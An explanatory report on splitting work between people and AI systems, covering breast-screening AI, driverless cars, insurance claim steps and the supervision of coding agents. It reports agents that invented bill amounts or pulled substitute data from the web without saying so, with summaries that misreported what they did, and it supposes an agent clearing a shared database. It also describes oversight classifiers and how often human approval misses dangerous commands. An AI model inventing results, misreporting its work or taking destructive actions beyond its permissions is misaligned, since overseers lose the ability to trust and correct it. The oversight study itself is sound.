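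PRAIM is more useful for showing what people add when they check a machine's easiest cases. Radiologists in the AI group still read all 154,891 examinations that the system had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of the women examined, and 20 of those recalled had cancer. That is about one in 95, compared with about one in seven of all women recalled in the AI group. Reading a scan tagged as normal took 39 seconds on average, so if both radiologists took that long, their combined reading time was about 170 hours for each cancer found.

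In the error formula's terms, the radiologists made 20 corrections and 1,885 false corrections. The checking could still be worthwhile, because a missed cancer can kill, while an unnecessary recall usually means a few anxious days and some more tests. But the radiologists might find more cancers if they used the same 170 hours to examine suspicious scans.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. The system classified the comparison group's scans too, without showing anyone the result. Among the 107,164 of those scans it rated normal, radiologists found 25 cancers, or 2.3 per 10,000. The rate was 1.3 per 10,000 among scans rated normal in the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the software that displayed the tag. The lower rate suggests automation bias, but radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose scans were rated normal (1.2% compared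 with 1.1%), which would be unexpected if they had stopped looking. Because there were so few cancers and radiologists chose their own software, chance or selection could explain the difference.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading, and would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group while recalling 15% fewer women. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before, although a much larger share of those scans would contain cancer.

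A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tried this in a prospective study of 31,301 women, published in March 2026. Transpara cleared the low-risk scans alone, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists had 63.6% less work. The programme found one more cancer per 1,000 women than standard double reading, but recalled seven more women per 1,000. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammograms, while the rates stayed about the same in tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

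| Study | Who read the low-risk scans | Cancers found per 1,000 women, standard and with AI | Women recalled per 1,000, standard and with AI | Change in human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, randomised | One radiologist | 5.0 and 6.4 | 19 and 21 | −44% |
| PRAIM, observational | Two radiologists | 5.7 and 6.7 | 38 and 37 | Not measured |
| PRAIM, recalculated | Nobody | 5.7 and 6.7 | 38 and 33 | −57% |
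| Spanish study, prospective | Nobody | 6.3 and 7.3 | 48 and 55 | −64% |

Screening with AI detected between 1.0 and 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, whether two radiologists, one or none read the low-risk scans. Leaving scans unread cannot increase detection, so the gain must come from AI support on the more suspicious scans. The number of radiologists who read the low-risk scans seems to matter much less. However, the studies used different software in different countries, and none compared one reader with no reader on the same women.

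Retrospective studies support the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes an analysis of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. Sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI systems could on their own clear an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays, with a sensitivity of 97.8%.

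Some autonomous systems are already on the market. In April 2018, US regulators authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. In September 2026, Vara received the first European certification for AI that clears mammograms alone, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The certification applies only to organised screening, and at least one radiologist must read every examination that the system does not classify as clearly normal. Vara cites PRAIM as evidence, but radiologists read every scan in that study.

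Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the system immediately. Its main safeguard is software that monitors each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls, and returns the site to full human reading if anything moves outside set limits. The detection rate would be a poor indicator of missed cancers. Going by PRAIM's figures, a site that screens 20,000 women a year finds about 130 cancers, only one or two of them in scans that the system tags as normal. If a fault tripled that number, the site would find about three fewer cancers a year, but the total typically varies by about 11 through chance alone. Staff would have to detect the fault from the other measures, or radiologists would have to read a sample of the scans tagged as normal.

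A randomised trial would not easily settle the matter either. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in PRAIM's tagged scans amount to about 0.08 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Even if every such cancer became an interval cancer, a trial would need about four million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A much smaller trial using MASAI's 20% margin could rule out a rise of more than 0.35 per 1,000. A programme that stops reading low-risk scans must therefore decide how much undetected harm it would accept to save radiologists' time.

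### Cars that need constant watching

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This is close to full supervision, except that the driver cannot review the car's decisions before they take effect. The driver has less time than a radiologist, who can look at a scan for another minute, because a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 31 metres every second.

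The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the linked Highway Loss Data Institute, both US research bodies, have looked for a safety benefit from partial automation. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles than those without these features. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction. Partial automation in BMWs from 2013–17 also had no significant extra effect.

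Claims records do not show what kind of road a crash happened on or whether the automation was switched on, so minor collisions in town could hide a benefit on motorways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore used police reports to examine only the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. Rogues with ProPILOT had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance features, but those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 54% fewer.

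But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use ProPILOT. The difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. The lower crash rate is probably due to other differences in the cars or their owners, not the automation. These cars are now old, and newer systems may do better, but that would be hard to prove with the same study design.

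*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a month-long study in which drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some did this while still meeting the system's demands for attention, for example by nudging the steering wheel every few seconds. Like the students who kept uncovering circuit boards after they had stopped looking closely, these drivers completed the required check without paying the attention it was meant to ensure.

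Crash and claims records cannot show how long a driver took to regain control, so they do not distinguish drivers who reacted too late from those who never noticed the danger. Drivers have little time in either case. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 90 metres in the three seconds a driver might need to look up, understand the situation and start braking. A system that gives no warning because it has not detected its own error leaves the driver even less time.

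Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles, so the person drives while the machine monitors for imminent collisions and brakes if needed. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without crash-avoidance features. These figures may again reflect other differences between the cars, but the Highway Loss Data Institute's studies of insurance claims have also linked features that warn or intervene in an emergency to fewer claims. Fitts and his co-authors had recommended the same reversal for air traffic control.

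### Cars without a driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a form of case allocation. Its cars accept trips only within the company's service areas and do all the driving on those trips. The allocation therefore depends mainly on place, not on an estimate of how well a car would handle each trip.

IIHS published the main independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Its researchers read crash descriptions in federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 that Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports for human drivers in the same cities and years. The cars were also involved in 81% fewer injury crashes.

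This method may understate Waymo's advantage, because the researchers counted every Waymo crash that had to be reported, but only those human-driver crashes that were reported. Results also varied considerably between cities. ConsumerAffairs (2026) gives Waymo a crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin. IIHS added a caution about the Austin figure.

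Waymo publishes a more recent comparison that covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about three instead of 58. In Austin, the injury-crash rate was 84% lower, so the IIHS figure for all crashes there does not seem to reflect a lasting problem with injuries.

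Waymo chose the method, but the method uses crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo adjusted the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. It could not adjust for time of day, and the cities where it operates have little snow.

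The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people in older cars without emergency braking. It is the right baseline for estimating what happens if driverless taxis replace typical driving in the same places. Choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober, attentive person in a new car with emergency braking requires a different comparison. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

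### What the comparisons can tell a designer

Comparing the two bodies of driving research does not show that full supervision fails while machine ownership works, because too many other things differ between them.

| | Partial automation in the Nissan and BMW studies | Driverless operation at Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Private cars from 2013–19 | One company's taxi fleet |
| Roads | All public roads, with automation intended mainly for motorways | City streets in selected areas |
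| Comparison | The same models without the feature | All human drivers in the same areas |
| Automation in use at the crash | Unknown | Yes |
| Person responsible for watching | The car's driver | Nobody in the car |

The Nissan studies measure what partial automation adds to a car that already has emergency braking, which is a harder test than beating the average driver. Waymo's cars have much more capable software than a 2018 Nissan Rogue. Adding a human driver to a Waymo car might make it more dangerous, safer or neither. Partial automation needs a supervisor because it cannot yet own the task of driving, and a Rogue without a driver would crash almost immediately.

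A fairer test would compare the same cars with and without a supervisor. Waymo came close to running one. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo vehicles, 64 in driverless operation and 25 with a person supervising. IIHS calculated a crash rate only for the driverless miles. A rate for the supervised miles would still be hard to interpret if Waymo used supervisors mainly when testing new software or driving on unfamiliar streets, since crashes are more likely then anyway.

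The evidence for driverless operation also comes from a single company, Waymo. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox vehicles and 10 involving other companies' vehicles, but had no mileage data to calculate their crash rates. Waymo's record shows that a machine can own city driving within limits and crash less than people do, but not that another company would get the same result by removing the driver.

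Screening comes closer to a comparison of designs, because programmes can change who reads a scan while keeping the images, clinics and patients the same. MASAI gives good evidence that a second radiologist adds little on most mammograms when AI supports the first. PRAIM suggests that even the first radiologist adds little on the scans that AI classifies as normal with the most confidence. A programme that accepts both findings would still have reason to keep radiologists on the other scans, where AI alerts led them to find 204 cancers on scans they had first called normal.

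The two fields also differ in how much time a person has to correct a mistake. Supervision may work in screening because the image does not change and a radiologist can look again after an alert. A driver supervising a car has to notice and correct a mistake before the car hits something, and she may not have time even if she is watching. Insurance claims resemble mammograms in this respect, so the weak results for partial driving automation are not a good reason to abandon human review of claims. They are a stronger warning against asking a person to watch a fast system continuously and step in at the last second.

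## Dividing the steps of a single job

An insurer can divide up the steps of each food claim rather than the claims themselves. It then has to list the steps, choose who does each one, specify what each handoff includes, and decide who may send work back.

Suppose the AI system gathers the facts by reading the receipts, finding the relevant policy clause and looking up the power cut. The handler then decides whether to pay and how much. The file she receives should show where each fact came from, so she can open the original receipt if a figure looks odd. It should also list anything the AI system could not read or did not look for, since a gap in a tidy file is easy to overlook. If the file also includes a recommended payout, she is back to supervising the AI system.

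The handler needs a way to return a claim when the file is not good enough, for example because a receipt is illegible. Otherwise she will guess or redo the AI system's step herself. Likewise, if she approves A$2,500 under a policy that covers A$500 of food, the payment software should return the decision to her instead of paying the claim.

### How errors pass through a handoff

The case for dividing a job is that the person and the AI system may be good at different steps. In this invented example, a claim comes out right only if both steps are done correctly, and mistakes in the two steps are independent.

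| Who does the work | Facts right | Decision right | Whole claim right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Handler alone | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |
| AI system gathers facts, handler decides | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Each party is weak at one step, so dividing the steps between them is more accurate than having either do the whole job, although it still gets about one claim in seven wrong.

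A check at the next handoff can improve on this. If the payment software catches half of the handler's wrong decisions and she corrects them, the second step succeeds 95% of the time and the whole claim about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). Catching half of the AI system's errors instead would raise the total to only 87.8%, because the first step has fewer errors to catch. If the software's warnings also lead the handler to change 2% of her correct decisions to wrong ones, the total falls from 90% to 88.5%. A reviewer who examined the finished claim and caught half of all errors, without adding any, would reach 92.8% but would have to check both the documents and the decision.

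The handoff can also introduce errors, such as when the handler misreads a date in the file. In the example, dividing the job beats having the handler work alone as long as the handoff spoils no more than about one in ten of the claims that would otherwise come out right. Five handoffs that each spoiled 2% of claims would use up nearly all of the advantage, so cutting a job into many small pieces is risky.

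In practice, steps are seldom independent. If both parties fail on the same difficult claims, the overall success rate can be as high as 90% even without any check. The handler may also notice a wrong fact while deciding. But if the AI system reads A$250 as A$350 and nothing looks strange, she will correctly calculate a payout from the wrong figure, and someone who later checks only her reasoning will find no error.

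### Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal for radiology

In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in an editorial in *Radiology* that radiologists and AI systems should have separate roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, describes three arrangements. In the first, the AI system starts, for example by compiling the patient's background from health records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist starts and the AI system does later work such as writing the report and recommending follow-up. In the third, called case allocation, the AI system handles some cases, a radiologist handles others, and both work on the rest.

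Rajpurkar and Topol's main reason for dividing the work is that people use AI advice badly. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* quotes them as saying that combining the radiologist's and the AI's work in one process can lead to "automation neglect and automation bias". Automation neglect means under-reliance. If only one of them interprets the image, there is no advice about it to misuse. Rajpurkar and Topol also blame unclear workflows, worries about liability and payment systems that give hospitals little reason to use AI.

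The editorial makes an argument but does not report a trial. The failures of AI advice are evidence against one design, but they do not show that another would do better. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes. In Radiology Today, Rajpurkar calls case allocation "the most promising approach", and the breast-screening studies give that arrangement some support but provide little evidence about the other two.

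Separating the steps would not remove every bias either. An AI system that summarises a patient's records and leaves out an old cancer can mislead the radiologist before she sees the image. When the AI system comes last, a mistake in the report reaches the patient's doctor unless the radiologist reads the report, which would mean checking the AI system's work. The boundary between dividing the work and supervising it is also easy to blur. In one of the press release's examples, a trauma centre uses the AI-first arrangement to review chest X-rays overnight, but if the radiologist is given the AI system's reading in the morning, she is supervising the system.

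### Three experiments that assigned subtasks in advance

Direct evidence is scarce. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their small average gain was not clearly different from zero. The experiments have little in common, and only one tested step allocation as defined here.

In a 2021 study, Min Hun Lee and colleagues divided the job of assessing rehabilitation patients between physical therapists and an AI system. The therapists looked at an analysis of each patient and gave the AI system feedback on individual features in it. The AI system then produced the assessment from its training data and this feedback. Its assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI system without the feedback and 75% for the therapists alone. This reversed the usual order, in which a person gives the final answer,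 so the therapists had no chance to overrule a correct assessment.

Patrick Hemmer and colleagues (2023) tested case allocation by having an AI system classify the images on which it estimated it would do better than a person, and pass the rest to people. Together, the AI system and people scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI system alone and 67% for people alone.

In the third experiment, by Vivian Lai and colleagues (2022), an AI system summarised online posts and people edited the summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, better than the AI system's own (4.7) but worse than those that people wrote from scratch (5.8). Editing a complete draft is much closer to full supervision than to dividing the work. The two experiments that divided the work both showed gains, and the one that showed a loss mostly had people correcting the AI system's output, but two experiments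 are far too few to settle the matter.

Vaccaro and colleagues think most of the other experiments missed an opportunity. They suggest that results on decision tasks might have been better if the AI had done only the parts at which it clearly beat people, instead of making the whole decision. They suspect that people already divide the work in a similar way when they create text or images with AI, since the person can supply the idea and let the AI fill in the routine parts.

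### An AI system that takes the patient's history

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Google researchers of a version of the company's medical chatbot, AMIE, that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second AI agent screens each message for such advice and can have the message rewritten up to three times. After the interview, the system writes a note for a physician with sections on what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.

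The physician sees all of this beside the full transcript. She can edit any part of the note, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation with the patient. She can use the transcript to check for questions nobody asked, since the note shows only what the patient said.

This design uses step allocation for the interview and full supervision for the diagnosis, because the physician starts from the AI system's answer. The researchers tested it on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. For comparison, the actors also presented each case to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, both under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had done the interview.

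The system's questions covered about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. After review, the leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of the system's cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Physicians spent about 40% less time overseeing the system than physicians in an earlier study spent on complete text consultations.

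According to independent raters, the reviewing physicians' edits improved the AI system's list of likely diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits helped more often when clinicians had written the note (12 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 for the others). The error formula would predict this, because those notes left more to correct. The raters considered the physicians' final decisions appropriate in only half of the AI system's cases. In most of the other cases, the physicians had not edited the notes properly.

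The clinicians had no experience of working this way, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them. Early-career physicians gave advice they were supposed to withhold in 28% of cases, compared with 10% for the AI system, so people can find it hard to keep to their own step. The results suggest that this AI system was better than these clinicians at the first step. More important for the choice of design, every group used the same division of labour, so the study does not show whether dividing the job works better than leaving it all to one physician, or whether physicians would diagnose better from a history with no suggested diagnosis attached.

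### Office work with AI agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing the designs in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. They recorded 48 freelance professionals and four AI agents doing 16 computer tasks, such as analysing data and designing a web page. The freelancers could use any tools they liked. Those who gave an AI tool a single step, such as suggesting design ideas, finished 24.3% faster than those who used no AI, while those who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long reviewing and debugging the result.

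Very few people are behind this apparently strong result for step allocation over supervision. About a quarter of the 48 people used AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the comparison is between roughly nine people and three. They also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues note that people with less expertise were more likely to hand over the whole task, and such people might have been slow anyway.

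The researchers also tried deliberately dividing a job between a person and an AI agent. The agent, Manus, had failed at a data analysis because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a demonstration and not an experiment, but it shows how one blocked step can make an AI system look incapable of a whole job.

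Wang and colleagues recommend giving agents the steps that a program can do reliably, such as cleaning a spreadsheet, and leaving people the steps that depend on seeing, such as reading a photographed bill. Like Fitts's list, this advice will become outdated. The agents they tested used models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which later systems have surpassed, so an organisation that follows the advice has to keep testing which steps to give to agents and which to people.

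Their most worrying examples show what an agent passes on when it fails. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another could not extract figures from the user's company reports, so it searched the web for other copies. A colleague who received either result would see finished work with no blanks. A summary of the agent's activity would not necessarily help, because the summaries tended to repeat the user's instruction, such as extracting data from the bills, even when the agent had done something else.

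A good handoff therefore has to include evidence. If each amount in the spreadsheet had an image of the line it came from, the next person could check a few amounts in seconds. Improving the step also helps. When the researchers gave the agent a description of how a person had done the job, it went through the bills one at a time and got them right.

### Consultants who chose their own division of labour

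In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) studied 244 management consultants who could use GPT-4 however they wished. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that the consultants worked for Boston Consulting Group and had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands to invest in. They read interview notes and business data, then wrote a memo to the chief executive.

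The researchers sorted them into three groups by how they had worked:

| Style | Share of consultants | How they used the AI system | Right brand | Persuasiveness of memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | For selected subtasks | Most accurate group | High |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Throughout, in constant back-and-forth | Less accurate than centaurs | High |
| Self-automators | 27% | For the whole task, with few or no changes | Less accurate than centaurs | Lower |

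The centaurs came closest to dividing the steps between themselves and the AI system. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. Among the self-automators, 44% submitted the AI system's output unchanged. Cyborgs challenged the AI system far more, but some asked it to check its own work and then believed its confident defence of a wrong answer. Candelon and colleagues also report that centaurs deepened their business knowledge and cyborgs learned to work with AI, while self-automators did neither.

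Candelon and colleagues recommend the centaur style when accuracy matters most. But nobody assigned the styles, so the centaurs may have been better analysts who saw less need for help. The ranking also leaves out people who had no AI. The 244 consultants appear to be the two groups with GPT-4 in a larger randomised experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which a third group did the same task without it. That third group chose the right brand 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for consultants with GPT-4 and 60% for those also trained to prompt it.

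About 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 were therefore right overall, and the centaurs could be the most accurate of them and still do worse than people without AI. The experimenters had hidden crucial details in the interview notes so that GPT-4 would go wrong unless a person guided it. GPT-4 made the consultants' work better and faster on a set of product-development tasks that suited it.

GPT-4 also improved the reasoning and presentation of the brand memos by 18–25%, as judged by graders who did not know the correct answer, even when the memos recommended the wrong brand. A chief executive who read only the memo would therefore see a better argument for a wrong recommendation if there had been an error at the analysis step.

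### When the steps depend on one another

All of this assumes that a job can be divided into separate steps. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, criticised designers who plan human-machine teams by deciding how much autonomy to give the machine, because this neglects how much team members depend on each other. Slides from IHMC (2017), the research institute where Johnson and several of his co-authors worked, also criticise dividing up functions, which they say "simplifies work to task decomposition".

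Google's medical system, for example, cannot take a history without starting to make a diagnosis. Partway through the interview, it forms a list of possible diagnoses and chooses its remaining questions to tell them apart. If the right diagnosis is not on that list, the system may never ask the question that would have revealed it. The physician then receives a history that fits the system's guess. Even if she ignores the suggested diagnosis, she is reasoning from facts that the system selected partly on the basis of that guess.

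How well two parties work separately is also a poor guide to how well they will work together. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on doing work tasks alone and on assisting a worker. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best assistant, and on three tasks the worker did better without any of the models. An insurer that picks the most accurate AI system for gathering facts could still end up with files that its handlers find hard to use.

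Malone concludes, more practically, that redesigning the whole process brings larger gains than dividing up its existing steps. He and his co-authors on the meta-analysis argue that inventing better ways to combine people and AI may matter as much as improving the technology. An insurer might find, for instance, that nobody needs to read receipts for spoiled food if it pays a fixed amount to every customer whose power was off for a day.

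These objections apply more to dividing a job carelessly than to dividing it at all, since even a redesigned process has steps to share out. Some steps are also easier to separate than others. Looking up whether the power failed on a given street hardly depends on the rest of the claim, while judging whether a customer is honest depends on nearly all of it. When steps depend on each other, people and AI systems can pass work back and forth, as in the rehabilitation experiment, where the AI system's assessment drew on the therapists' comments.

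An insurer can check whether it has divided the job at the right point by recording how often handlers send files back, phone customers for information the AI system should have requested, or reopen the original documents. If a handler reopens the receipts on most claims, she is repeating the AI system's step, and the insurer should either improve the file or have her read the receipts from the start.

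## Supervising AI agents that carry out long tasks

A claims handler reviews one recommendation at a time, but an AI agent may take hundreds of actions before it produces a result. Suppose the insurer asks a coding agent to raise the payout limit for spoiled food from A$500 to A$750 for power cuts from 1 July onwards. The agent searches the claims software, reads files, edits some of them, runs tests, investigates the failures and edits again. The finished change may be 40 lines of code, while the record of how the agent produced it runs to thousands of lines.

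Small error rates add up over that many actions. If the agent takes 200 actions and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, it has only a 13% chance of getting them all right. At 99.9% per action, that chance rises to 82%. These overall estimates are too low because agents correct some of their own mistakes, but agents also build on the mistakes they miss. If the agent assumes early on that the new limit depends on the date of the claim instead of the date of the power cut, it will probably write its tests on the same assumption, and the tests will pass despite the error.

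*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models used their own false claims as premises for further ones. In another experiment it cites, planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate, except in versions that reasoned before answering.

A developer who supervises an agent has to decide what to check and when. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from its capability. A developer can set up even a very capable agent to ask before every step.

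### One coding task under four arrangements

Suppose the agent makes two mistakes while changing the payout limit. It uses the wrong date, and when a test fails, it tries to clear a database that other teams share.

The developer can supervise the agent fully by approving every action. The agent pauses before each edit or command, and she allows or refuses it. She can stop the database command if she reads the request properly, but she may miss it among the many others. The wrong date is harder to catch because each edit looks reasonable by itself.

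She could instead agree on a plan with the agent and then let it work. This is a form of step allocation, in which she owns the main decisions and the agent owns the execution. If the plan includes the date, she can correct it in one sentence. But the plan won't include clearing the database, because the agent doesn't expect the test to fail.

A third option is to set permissions in advance. For example, the agent may edit the claims software and run tests but can't access shared databases. This limit works even when nobody is watching, but it doesn't prevent the error with the date, because the agent can still write incorrect code in the software it is allowed to edit.

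Finally, she could review only the finished code before it goes live. This is full supervision of one large output. She may notice the wrong date if she knows the rule, but by then the agent will have cleared the database.

| Arrangement | What the developer checks | Wrong date | Clearing the shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | Each edit or command | Easy to miss | She can stop it if she reads the request |
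| Agreeing a plan first | The intended steps | She can correct it if the plan mentions it | Not in the plan |
| Set permissions | Nothing during the work | Gets through | Blocked |
| Reviewing only the result | The finished code | She can correct it | Too late |

The arrangements catch different mistakes, so it makes sense to combine them. The developer could agree on the plan, block dangerous actions and review the result, without approving each action. This is an inference from an invented example, and none of the 2026 studies of agents compared all four arrangements on the same task.

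### How people answer approval requests

Until recently, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users to approve every action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are for safe, routine commands that a perfect reviewer would also approve, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

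Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission request. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a detection rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% for testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

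The company used the same commands to test auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through only 6 that they had refused.

By these counts, the testers would have added little as a second check. Together, the classifier and the testers stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those that it missed. As with the doctors in the clinical studies, the person and the machine tended to miss the same things.

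The exact figures may be unreliable. Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify a change of default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. The decline over a session may partly be a selection effect, since the testers who clicked through fastest would have reached 50 requests first. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands, which would be its false corrections. But the detection rate was only 13.6%, and the true rate would have to be far higher for human approval of every action to look like a reliable safeguard.

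Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must be changes of mind or matters of taste, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch errors. Still, users evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and concerns what the user wants, whereas a permission request may be the fortieth that afternoon and concern a command the user has never heard of.

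### What changes with experience

Many users choose not to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently, by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

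Part of the rise in interruptions may come simply from users switching off approval requests. They can then stop the agent only by interrupting it, whereas a user who approves each action can refuse a request. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it. The figures do not show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments or how many errors they miss.

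When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. So people do use interruptions to correct the agent, but the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, which would leave them little time to do it. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and people are unlikely to watch a screen attentively for that long.

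### How developers supervise agents in practice

Usage data record what people clicked but not what they were trying to achieve. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, and found four kinds of oversight work.

The developers set limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, for example by listing files it must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, sometimes writing the hardest piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They occasionally watched it work. They also reviewed the result, which was the kind of oversight they talked about most.

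The developers rarely monitored the agent live, and most never looked closely at its reasoning while it ran. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers broke large jobs into small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. A small task also limits how far an early mistake can spread. If the insurer's developer first asks for only the rule that decides which limit applies, she can check the date in a few lines before the agent builds anything on it.

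Two developers said that stopping an agent to correct it did not work well. One found that the agent failed to get back on track, so the developer had to change the instructions and start again. This makes planning more valuable, because a mistake that takes one sentence to fix in the plan may later require redoing the whole run.

Planning is difficult because developers do not know in advance how much detail the agent needs. One complained of having to specify the programming language even though it seemed obvious. Another said that if you describe a route from X to Y with a stop at T, the agent may build exactly that, when the sensible program would let the user choose how long to stop.

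How carefully developers reviewed the agent's code depended on what it was for. One who worked on a large existing system said, "I approve every single line." Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found the agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not written it and there was so much of it. Each time the agent fixed a problem, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else.

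The developers used shortcuts to cope with supervising the agents. Some checked the plan instead of the code, assuming that the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the code for anything odd, or trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One developer asked two different agents the same question and felt more confident if they agreed, although agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct if both agents make the same mistakes.

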